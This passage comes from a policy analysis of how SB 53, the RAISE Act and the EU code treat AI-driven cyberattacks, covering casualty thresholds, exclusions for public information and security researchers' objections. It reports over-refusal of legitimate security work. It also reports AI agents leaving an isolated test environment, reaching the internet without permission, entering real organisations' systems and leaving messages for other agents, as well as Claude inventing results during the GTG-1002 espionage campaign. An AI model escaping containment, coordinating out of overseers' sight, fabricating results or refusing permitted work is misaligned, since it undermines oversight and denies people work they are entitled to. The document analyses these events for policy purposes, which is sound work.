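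The real number could be higher. Saif Abed, a former NHS doctor, said in Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025) that harm from delayed treatment can appear months or years later. Hospitals also recorded harm in different ways. According to The Record, one large trust recorded none, and the health department's figures for 2024 show no excess deaths from any cyber incident.

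### Attacks on power and water

Known cyberattacks on power grids have caused short outages but no known deaths. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather, according to the security firm Dragos, but nobody has reported a death from it.

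Accidental blackouts are a better guide to the harm a longer attack could do. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where it lasted little more than a day. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the February 2021 winter storm, when millions of people lost power, though some of the 246 died in road accidents or from other effects of the cold.

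In 2015, researchers at Lloyd's of London and Cambridge modelled a cyberattack that would damage 50 generators and leave 93 million Americans without power. They expected deaths to rise but estimated only the economic cost, which ranged from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

In the best-known reported attack on a water system, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, said in 2021 that an intruder had raised the setting for lye in the water supply to more than 100 times its normal level before an operator reversed the change. The former city manager later said that an employee had probably done it by mistake.

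A 1993 accident in Milwaukee is a better guide to the possible scale. A parasite got through the city's water filters and made about 403,000 people ill, and researchers later estimated that 4,400 of them needed hospital care. To cause a similar outbreak, a hacker would have to disable the treatment process and keep the operators from noticing.

### Can statistics prove that 51 people were harmed?

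Excess deaths are the number of deaths above what researchers would have expected. If an attack raises hospital deaths by 34% to 38%, as Neprash and colleagues estimated, about a quarter of the patients who died would otherwise have left hospital alive. Nobody can tell which patients those were, and for any one patient who died, the attack more likely than not made no difference.

This would be a serious problem in a lawsuit by one family. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required parents who relied on statistics to show that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The hospital estimates are well below a doubling of risk.

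The Attorney General would have a better argument under SB 53, because the statute requires a certain number of deaths or serious injuries but not the victims' names. If 240 patients died when researchers would have expected 180, the state could argue that the attack probably killed about 60. No court has decided whether such an estimate is enough. The developer would dispute the figure of 180, and a modest increase in it could bring the number of deaths attributed to the attack below the required 51.

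Delayed care adds more steps to the causal chain. In the Synnovis case, the attack stopped the laboratory's computers, a test result came late, and the patient died amid several problems. Nick Woodier of England's health safety investigator told The Record that safety science focuses on contribution rather than direct causation. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" leaves room for that approach. The law's separate rule on loss of control requires only one death or injury, but it uses the stricter word "causing".

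The deaths must also come from a single incident, which is easier to show for an attack on one hospital network than for a series of attacks on unrelated hospitals.

Timing also makes incident reporting difficult. In 2026, Neprash and colleagues published their final estimates for attacks that ended in 2021. A developer with 15 days to report after discovering that an attack passed the threshold may not discover this for years. By contrast, a signatory of the EU code must report even one death linked to its model.

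These problems matter less for a frontier AI framework, because a developer assessing a foreseeable risk can use statistical estimates and does not have to identify any victims.

### A worked example: ten hospitals offline for two weeks

Suppose a model acting without human oversight shuts down the shared computer systems of ten hospitals for two weeks. The table uses figures from the two versions of the hospital study where possible, but the five-day stay, the 20% fall in admissions for both weeks, and the figure for other patients are assumptions.

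| Group | Assumptions | Number of patients | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients in hospital when the attack begins | 3,334 admissions a year at each hospital; average stay of five days; death rate up 1.27 to 1.40 points | About 457 | 5.8 to 6.4 |
| Medicare patients admitted during the outage | Admissions 20% below normal; death rate up 0.43 to 0.54 points in both weeks | About 1,026 | 4.4 to 5.5 |
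| All other patients at the ten hospitals | As many extra deaths as in the two Medicare groups combined | Not estimated | 10.2 to 11.9 |
| Patients at neighbouring hospitals | No effect | Not estimated | 0 |
| Total | | | About 20 to 24 |

The attack would not reach 51 on deaths alone. A two-week outage is worse than most of the attacks in the study. But even the working paper's highest estimate for severe attacks, a rise of 1.87 points among patients already in hospital, would bring the total to only about 28 deaths.

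Serious injuries could change the result. With one serious injury for each extra death, there would be 41 to 48 casualties, which is still too few. With two, there would be 61 to 72, which would be enough. No study has measured this ratio, so it is unclear whether the total would be high enough to count.

To qualify on deaths alone, the attack would have to hit 22 to 25 hospitals. The largest attack in the study affected 22, so this is possible. In May 2024, ransomware disrupted Ascension, an American chain with about 140 hospitals, for several weeks. At the rate in the example, an outage across 140 hospitals would cause roughly 300 extra deaths. Nobody has measured how many patients died because of the Ascension attack, and its hospitals differ in size and in how well they coped, so this is only a rough indication of scale.

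### Is the casualty test or the money test easier to meet?

For most cyberattacks, the money test is easier to meet and much easier to prove. NotPetya very probably did more than $1 billion in property damage, while no cyberattack has a confirmed toll anywhere near 51 people. Companies can document ruined computers with invoices and insurance claims, but a hospital often cannot say whether a patient would have lived without the attack.

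Hospital attacks are the main exception. McGlave and colleagues estimated that an average hospital lost about $1.5 million in revenue, so the ten hospitals in the example would lose about $15 million, plus the cost of repairs. Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital group, reported that its 2021 attack cost $112.7 million, but most of that was lost revenue, which might not count as property. It would take nine such attacks to pass $1 billion. A developer whose model could disable a large hospital network should therefore expect to reach the casualty threshold first, although the state would struggle to prove that the attack had crossed it.

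## Does it count if the attack knowledge was already public?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude risks from information a model outputs if people could already get much the same information elsewhere. This exclusion applies to information, not actions, so it probably makes little difference to cyberattacks, which count only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. It matters more for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where expert help from a model is enough to count.

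### How the wording changed

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the information must be "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The source could be a website, a textbook or a database, but not another foundation model. The exclusion in California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) used different tests:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
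|---|---|---|
| How easy the information must be to get | "Reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | "Publicly accessible" |
| How similar it must be | Not stated | "In a substantially similar form" |
| AI models that do not count as a public source | Models large enough for the bill to cover, and their derivatives | All foundation models |

The "ordinary person" test would have made SB 1047's exclusion harder to use in some cases. If the only other copy of an exploit were in a professional database that costs $20,000 a year, an ordinary person could not reasonably get it, so the exclusion would probably not have applied. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that a database is public if anyone can pay to use it. SB 1047 did not make clear whether the ordinary person also had to understand what they found.

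SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about whether another AI model counts as a public source. SB 1047 disqualified only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with their derivatives. A smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could have been a public source, so each new open-weight release might have widened the exclusion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

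SB 53 does not settle what happens when someone uses a model to write an exploit and then posts it on a website. A developer could argue that the website is now the source, while the Attorney General could reply that the information still came from a foundation model. The developer's argument seems better, since anyone can now get the exploit without using AI.

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) summarizes the exclusion in both states' laws as covering information available from "another source", which omits the rule on foundation models. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information, so a developer would have had to argue that its model did not "materially" enable the harm.

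### The argument about marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond older tools such as search engines, because evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks was growing but still inconclusive.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this reasoning to defend SB 53's list of harms, arguing that each ability on the list had once required expert knowledge. A search engine might help someone identify the deadliest pathogens, but a model could combine that information and guide the person in making one. The committee made the same point about large cyberattacks, which had once required a skilled computer scientist.

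Marginal risk is a good argument for the public-information exclusion, but the committee described the exclusion only as a response to opposition.

The exclusion is also a cruder test than marginal risk, because it depends on whether similar information was available, not on how much the model helped. Suppose the knowledge needed for an attack is scattered across 200 web pages, and a criminal would need three months to collect and test it. A model that does this in an hour adds a great deal of risk, yet its developer could argue that every fact was already public. The Attorney General could answer that the finished plan was not public in a similar form. The committee's pathogen example supports the Attorney General, because the new danger in that example comes from combining public information.

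The "substantially easier or more likely" test in the New York State Legislature's March 2025 draft came closer to measuring marginal risk directly.

Any such comparison depends on the starting point. An article in Lawfare argues that routine hacking no longer requires frontier models, because a criminal could get similar automation by running a model such as Qwen 3.6 on their own computer. By that measure, the newest frontier model adds little risk of routine attacks. SB 53's exclusion does not allow this argument. The disadvantage is that a company may have to assess abilities that criminals can already get for free. But if the law allowed it, each developer could point to its rivals' models, and their combined risk might go unassessed.

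### Five kinds of exploit knowledge

The table applies SB 53's exclusion to five things a model might give someone who asks for help. No court has interpreted the exclusion's wording.

| What the model provides | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| An explanation of a textbook technique | Yes |
| Exploit code that is already public, for a published flaw | Almost certainly |
| The first working exploit for a published flaw | Probably not |
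| Details of a previously unknown flaw | No |
| A new combination of known flaws | Probably not |

Courses and manuals explain common attack methods, so a model's general explanation of one is substantially similar to what is already public. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is still true once the model adapts the explanation to a particular company's network, because the plan for attacking that company is not public even if the method is.

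Disputes over **public exploit code** would be about whether a modified version is still substantially similar to the original. A translation into another programming language probably is. A repair is a harder case, because a model might change three lines and turn code that only crashes a program into code that takes control of it. The substantial similarity test that courts use in copyright cases would be a poor guide here, because it compares how two works express something, and two almost identical files can do very different amounts of damage.

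For the **first exploit for a published flaw**, a developer could argue that the flaw was no longer secret because the software fix shows which code changed. The Attorney General could reply that the public had only a description of the flaw, not a working exploit. The word "form" supports the Attorney General's position. The public description may also be incomplete. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

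An **unknown flaw** is not public knowledge, even if the program's source code is public. A developer might argue that anyone could have found the flaw by reading the code, but a better argument is that maintainers now treat some such discoveries as public. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, reports that Linux maintainers want a bug found with a language model to be treated as public. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. Even so, SB 53's exclusion does not apply if other people would need a foundation model to find the flaw.

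A **new combination** of known flaws matters because one flaw often gives an attacker only partial access, and several used in sequence can give full control. Even if every flaw was public, the attacker still lacked the working sequence. A developer could argue more plausibly that the knowledge was already public if a researcher had published nearly the same sequence for an earlier version of the software.

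### How quickly do models turn fixes into exploits?

Whether SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information covers an exploit may depend on the date. Suppose a model writes the first exploit for a flaw on Monday, a researcher posts similar code on Saturday and a criminal attacks on Sunday. The law does not specify which date matters. The date of the model's answer fits the wording best, because the exclusion describes information that a model "outputs" and that "is" otherwise accessible.

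People used to need weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, then tested how quickly the company's models could do it:

- Firefox: the team gave models 18 published security fixes. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours.
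- Windows: the team used 21 fixes, without access to the source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000.

In the Firefox test, the exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, not the whole browser. Attackers would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

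Open-weight models can now do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Recorded attacks have not yet shown the same acceleration. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median time from publication to listing was two to five days in each year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after publication in 2026, later than in the previous six years. The researchers suggest that defenders may be keeping up, or that attackers may not yet be using these models at scale or in ways the records capture.

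The attack data for 2026 cover only flaws published by mid-July. GLM 5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview in April, so the data provide little evidence about what happens once anyone can download a model this capable.

The five-day median also suggests that public exploit code often appears soon after a model could have written it. But at any given time, some new flaws have no public exploit yet. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 published flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A developer whose model can write exploits within hours should therefore assume that it will write some before any public version exists.

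### Does the exclusion cover what a model does?

The exclusion covers "information that a frontier model outputs", while the cyber clause covers a model "engaging in conduct". If a model breaks into a bank on its own with a well-known exploit, the bank loses money because of the break-in, not because of information the model gave someone. On this reading, the exclusion does not apply, even if every step was already public.

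A developer could object that a language model acts only by producing output, such as a command that other software carries out. SB 53 gives this argument some support, because it defines an AI model as a system that generates "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". If the model's commands are information that anyone could have looked up, the developer could say that the exclusion applies.

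A court would probably reject this argument because it would exclude many of the attacks the cyber clause is meant to cover. WannaCry, the malware that disrupted English hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used, when the exploit was already public. If a model launched a similar attack without supervision, it would be strange for the law to ignore the damage just because the method was well known. A developer should therefore include published exploits when it tests whether a model could carry out an attack alone.

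The exclusion would have mattered much more under a cyber clause that covered assistance. Under SB 1047, for example, a developer whose model gave "precise instructions" for an attack could have avoided the clause by showing that an ordinary person could find the same instructions. By September 2025, legislators had added the exclusion to SB 53 but removed assistance with cyberattacks from the bill, so the exclusion had little effect on the bill's coverage of cyber risk.

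Weapons are different because SB 53 still counts "expert-level assistance", much of which is information. A developer assessing that risk has to compare the model's answers with textbooks, journals and websites. The developer can exclude an answer that repeats a published paper, but probably not one that corrects the paper's mistakes or fills in missing steps.

### Harm caused with other software

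SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also exclude harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This could matter for cyberattacks, since AI agents normally work through ordinary programs. In the Windows test, Xiao and colleagues gave the models a text editor, a command line and standard tools for analysing software, the same kinds of tools professionals use every day.

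Using such tools does not bring an attack within the exclusion. The model's contribution still matters, and the Firefox results show one way to measure it. The researchers gave six models the same tools and fixes, so the tools cannot explain the difference in results. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, the next best model produced two, and some produced none.

SB 1047's exclusion was more generous to developers in one respect, because it applied if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's *ability* to cause the harm. Suppose a model chooses a hospital as its target, runs an existing hacking program without changing it and shuts the hospital down. The model did not make the program more powerful, so the developer could have relied on SB 1047's exclusion. SB 53's exclusion depends on whether the model contributed to the harm itself, and choosing the target and launching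 the attack probably count.

The exclusion fits cases where the model played only a minor part. If criminals build a model into their ransomware only to translate the ransom note, the ransomware would have locked the victims' files anyway. SB 53 would probably not cover that harm even without the exclusion, because its main definition already requires the model to contribute materially.

Harder cases could arise when a customer combines a frontier model with the customer's own software. Suppose the customer's program selects 5,000 targets and runs the exploits, while the model only reads error messages and suggests what to try next. The model probably made a material contribution if the attacks would have stalled at the first error without its suggestions, though its developer could argue that the program did the damage.

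## What have security researchers objected to?

Security researchers have objected that developers may respond to the laws by blocking any request that looks like hacking, and have objected less to how the laws define cyber harm. Other specialists think the triggers are too weak or would work too late. The security profession has organised little opposition, and business groups led the campaigns against both California bills.

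### Who spoke for the security field?

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) named trade and business groups as the opponents of SB 1047, and the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 did the same for that bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* is also part of the general opposition. Its signatories objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

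Four responses came from organisations closer to computer security:

- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that often defends security researchers, took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047. EFF (2024) found the definitions vague and objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions proved wrong.
- Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aims of SB 1047 but wanted changes to protect open-source developers.
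- HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws, commented on drafts of the EU code. Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, welcomed the final version, which encourages the kind of testing HackerOne sells.
- disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for good-faith security research, reviewed ten state bills in August 2026 in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

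Only disclose.io examined the wording of the cyber triggers closely. It concluded that none of the bills regulates researchers or makes them liable, so its objection is about side effects.

### Defenders and attackers need the same skill

To repair a flaw, a security team usually needs to know whether anyone could exploit it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A working exploit also lets the team check that its repair works, but a criminal could use the same code in an attack.

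Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threats policy at the AI developer Anthropic, also told a California legislative hearing on August 10 that attack and defense rely on the same ability to find flaws, according to the transcript published by CalMatters (2026).

The reply is that the laws define a harm rather than a skill. SB 53's cyber clause excludes work that a person directs, and no authorised security test comes near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But disclose.io points out that the exclusion may not cover an AI scanner that tests a client's network overnight, because it may have no meaningful human oversight at the time. Only the size of the harm would then keep the test outside the definition.

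### A model cannot see what the user intends

EFF quoted an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by also refusing to write ordinary ones.

In draft guidance quoted by disclose.io, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly accepts that writing software or probing a system "may not be easily distinguished" as research or misuse without more context.

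Developers can get some of that context from outside the conversation. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the California hearing that the company looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and over time. Anthropic and OpenAI also run programmes that give verified security workers fewer refusals. They have reason to be careful about a user's explanation, since the reporters Soni and Singh write that attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting the work as defensive.

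The objection is weaker against a risk assessment, because a developer can estimate a model's danger without guessing what each user wants. It can assume that some users are criminals and ask how much the model would help them.

### Will developers refuse legitimate security work?

disclose.io explains step by step how a law with a $1 billion threshold could affect a researcher with an ordinary account. A framework has to deal with cyberattacks, so the developer adds safeguards against them. Because those safeguards cannot reliably separate research from misuse, they block some of both. The group labels the last step, that state law makes the safeguards stricter than they would otherwise be, as an inference.

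There is good evidence that AI models' refusals obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It added that this experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

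Bianco (2026), of the security company Cisco Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that this kind of delay hurts only defenders, because attackers can choose a model that does not refuse. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a substitute ready.

Verification programmes help, but they are slow. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product they were working on. Claude found one with a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer complained that getting verified takes several business days, requires an identity document and means giving up exemptions from data retention. Specialists told InternetUA that even verified users can get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal of the same request the next.

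Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argues in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the problem is that incident responders lack a verified way around the safeguards, not the safeguards themselves. The existing programmes do not fully solve this, since a company cannot wait days for approval during a break-in.

None of this shows that SB 53 caused the refusals, and disclose.io acknowledges that AI companies were refusing offensive hacking requests before legislators drafted these bills. It worries that the laws give companies a reason never to relax those restrictions. It proposes defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, as Connecticut does, and adding a sentence to each law stating that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. Neither change would weaken the reporting of real attacks. The group also wants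 developers to publish how researchers without an institution can qualify for access.

### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter is the largest organised protest by security specialists over a cyber-capable model, but it opposed a federal order, not a frontier AI law.

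Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the White House was apparently alarmed by Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. The signatories argued that several other models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, so the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still get the same capability elsewhere.

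The government had reasons too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, unauthorised people had reportedly accessed restricted models, and users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones. The signatories' argument is also weaker for Mythos 5 than for Fable. Stamos himself said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

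### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over who uses the model and cannot keep its safeguards in place. Nate Gleason, who leads research on cyber and infrastructure resilience at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the California hearing that users can remove the safeguards, and can do so again after an update. Open-weight developers therefore cannot fully meet a legal requirement to prevent misuse.

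The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only models a developer still controlled. That assurance did not address another duty in the version of the bill the committee was analysing, which required reasonable safeguards against critical harm from copies of a model, including copies from which someone had removed the protections.

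Defenders would lose models they can run on their own systems if developers stopped publishing weights. Gleason said that Livermore runs open-weight models on classified networks, and that power companies can use such models on control data they are legally forbidden to send elsewhere. He said the only practical options for a capable model on an isolated industrial network are now Chinese.

Security specialists disagree about how much of the risk comes from open-weight models. Guru wants developers to test any sufficiently capable open-weight model before release. She said attackers now split an operation into simple steps, give some to less capable open-weight models and return to a frontier model to finish. The law firm Mishcon de Reya counters in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that the Hugging Face intrusion came from a closed model held by a leading laboratory.

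### How well do hacking tests predict real attacks?

During the drafting of the EU code, Hugging Face wrote in *EU AI Act* (2024) that cyber offence was better grounded in specific kinds of harm than most of the other listed risks. But it doubted that developers could connect the risk to measurable features of a model without knowing how someone would deploy it.

Since then, the tests have been a reasonable guide to the direction of progress. Guru testified that Anthropic's models had scored close to zero on its cyber tests two years earlier and began beating human competitors in hacking contests in 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review, for 27 years.

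The tests are a poorer guide to how much damage a particular model will do:

- **They measure ability without the usual protections.** Developers often turn safeguards off to see what a model can do. Lindsay explained that the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion ran without the filters that normally block high-risk activity. A high score does not show how often a customer could get the same result.
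- **They usually examine one model at a time.** If criminals divide an attack between several models, a test of any one of them may miss what the combination can do.
- **The practice networks may not resemble real ones.** Anthropic's witness asked legislators to support tests that simulate California's most critical networks. Livermore is building tests for energy systems that also estimate how much a model helps an attacker.

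More realistic tests also carry risks. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The company had told the model that it had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open. Guru said the model used very basic techniques. The cases show that skills from a staged challenge can work on real targets, but they don't show how often this would happen or how much it would harm the victims.

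Which models a legal trigger covers also depends on the test it uses. A law that applied to every model that can write a proof of concept would have covered Fable and several older models. A test of whether a model can complete an attack on its own would have separated Mythos from the rest. Lawmakers could reasonably use either test to decide when a developer must investigate further.

### Should the law punish the attacker instead?

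Industry has made this argument more forcefully than security researchers have. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* compares investigating an AI developer over a phishing email to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. EFF argued more mildly that developers cannot control what people do with a model after release.

Computer crime law does not help much when no person intended the crime. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that in this summer's incidents "there was no attacker" and no human directed the intrusions.

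It also gives researchers less protection than they might expect. Under federal policy, prosecutors should decline cases over good-faith security research, but disclose.io notes that defendants cannot enforce it in court. Relying on criminal law alone would leave this problem in place too.

### Which objections apply to a disclosure law?

SB 1047 could have blocked a release, as the EU code can, while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rely on disclosure. The strength of an objection can therefore depend on which law it addresses.

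| Objection | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 and the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| The skill also serves defenders | Weak: the developer can describe the risk and still offer the skill | Strong: withholding the model also withholds it from defenders |
| A model cannot see intent | Weak: the risk assessment does not depend on each user's intent | Strong where release depends on safeguards against misuse |
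| Developers will refuse legitimate work | Plausible, but nobody has shown that the laws increased refusals | Stronger: more refusals may be the price of release |
| Open-weight developers suffer most | Weak: the laws do not forbid publishing weights | Strong: the developer cannot rely on monitoring or closing accounts |
| Tests predict real harm poorly | Partly applies: a published summary may mislead readers | Strong: a wrong result could block a useful model or release a dangerous one |
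| Criminal law already punishes attackers | Weak: a conviction does not tell the state what models can do | Partly applies, but punishment comes after the damage |

Disclosure laws can still contribute to the problem of refusals, because a company must keep the cyber safeguards promised in its framework even when they obstruct defenders. But the company can revise its framework, whereas a developer subject to a release ban would need to persuade a regulator or a court.

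### Experts who think the triggers are too weak or too late

The clearest criticism from this side came at the August hearing, though not all of it was from security specialists. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious attack costing less than $1 billion. Snow confirmed that the state knew about the summer's intrusions through voluntary public disclosure, not because anyone was required to report them. Asked whether the thresholds gave his office enough information, he said the office was still evaluating them.

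Guru questioned the size test and asked whether legislators should lower the training threshold. She said that less capable models were also doing dangerous things, and that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. Gleason agreed that attackers can do a lot of damage without the best models. But lowering the threshold would not make smaller attacks reportable.

Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks expected it to be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model, so even an attack large enough to count might go unrecognised. For example, Guru said at the hearing that nobody had linked AI to the July break-ins at roughly 30 Minnesota water systems, but Gleason, discussing the same wave of attacks, cited an industry report that attackers had used frontier models to study industrial controls and plan damage.

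The concern about timing is strongest for software patches. In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, about 50 organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Guru said that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and that patching old systems often means shutting them down. Gleason considered the problem ten times harder for industrial equipment, because a utility may have to cut the power or send someone to every substation. Some defenders can block known attacks at the firewall until they install a patch, but this doesn't fix the flaw.

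These delays support both camps, because defenders need capable models quickly to start repairs and need warning before criminals get the same ability. SB 53's incident reports mostly come too late to give that warning. The abandoned July 2025 proposal for notice when a model first crossed a dangerous-capability threshold would have worked better, but the notice would have gone only to the Attorney General, not to the people who run hospitals and water systems.

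## Would the AI-run intrusions seen so far meet the definitions?

None of the intrusions that AI models have run or helped to run since 2025 is publicly known to have caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. No developer therefore clearly had to report one under SB 53, although the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face comes close under a category that requires no harm. The EU code would require reports of most of them. Several also bear on whether developers must now treat a very large unsupervised cyberattack as a foreseeable risk.

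Some of these events happened before SB 53 took effect, and all of them happened before the RAISE Act takes effect. The comparisons here apply the laws' current wording to every event. They also assume that each model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is doubtful for some of Anthropic's models.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires a frontier developer to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of any event involving unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or deception of the developer.

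One person's broken wrist would meet the injury test in the weights and loss-of-control categories, because "bodily injury" need not be serious. The catastrophic risk category counts only deaths and serious injuries, and requires at least 51 in total.

In September 2025, the California State Assembly's privacy committee noted that legislators had narrowed some categories in earlier drafts to incidents that actually result in harm. That change matters more to the cases below than anything in the cyber clause.

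The deception category still requires no harm, but it is easy to overlook. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, omits it and describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

The report can be brief. The state's form asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

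### Two campaigns that people directed

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic (2025) said the agent had carried out operations on the victims' networks, which is more than giving the criminal advice.

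If all 17 victims had paid the highest ransom, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of SB 53's threshold. The campaign also does not meet the autonomy condition, because the statute covers extortion only when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic later wrote that humans in this campaign "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

The second campaign is a harder case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful". Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself.

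People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. These approvals were quick. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

To meet SB 53's definition, an attack must have had no meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision". Anthropic described "minimal human oversight" and an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but it also referred to "human supervision" and said that people held "strategic supervisory roles". The attack probably does not meet the definition, because the operators could have stopped it at each approval. They also had reason to read what they approved, since Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have passwords that did not work.

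Security specialists were sceptical of the estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Their doubt makes little difference under SB 53, because a lower share would mean that people did more of the work, which would put the campaign further outside the clause.

Nobody has publicly estimated the value of what GTG-1002 took. Stolen secrets are also hard to count as lost property, so even a far larger espionage campaign could fall short of the statute's $1 billion threshold.

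### The Hugging Face intrusion

No person directed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
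| May 12 | During training, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal server |
| May 26 | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the server, and OpenAI's security team opened an incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI finished rebuilding the server; agents regained internet access and set up a new message board |
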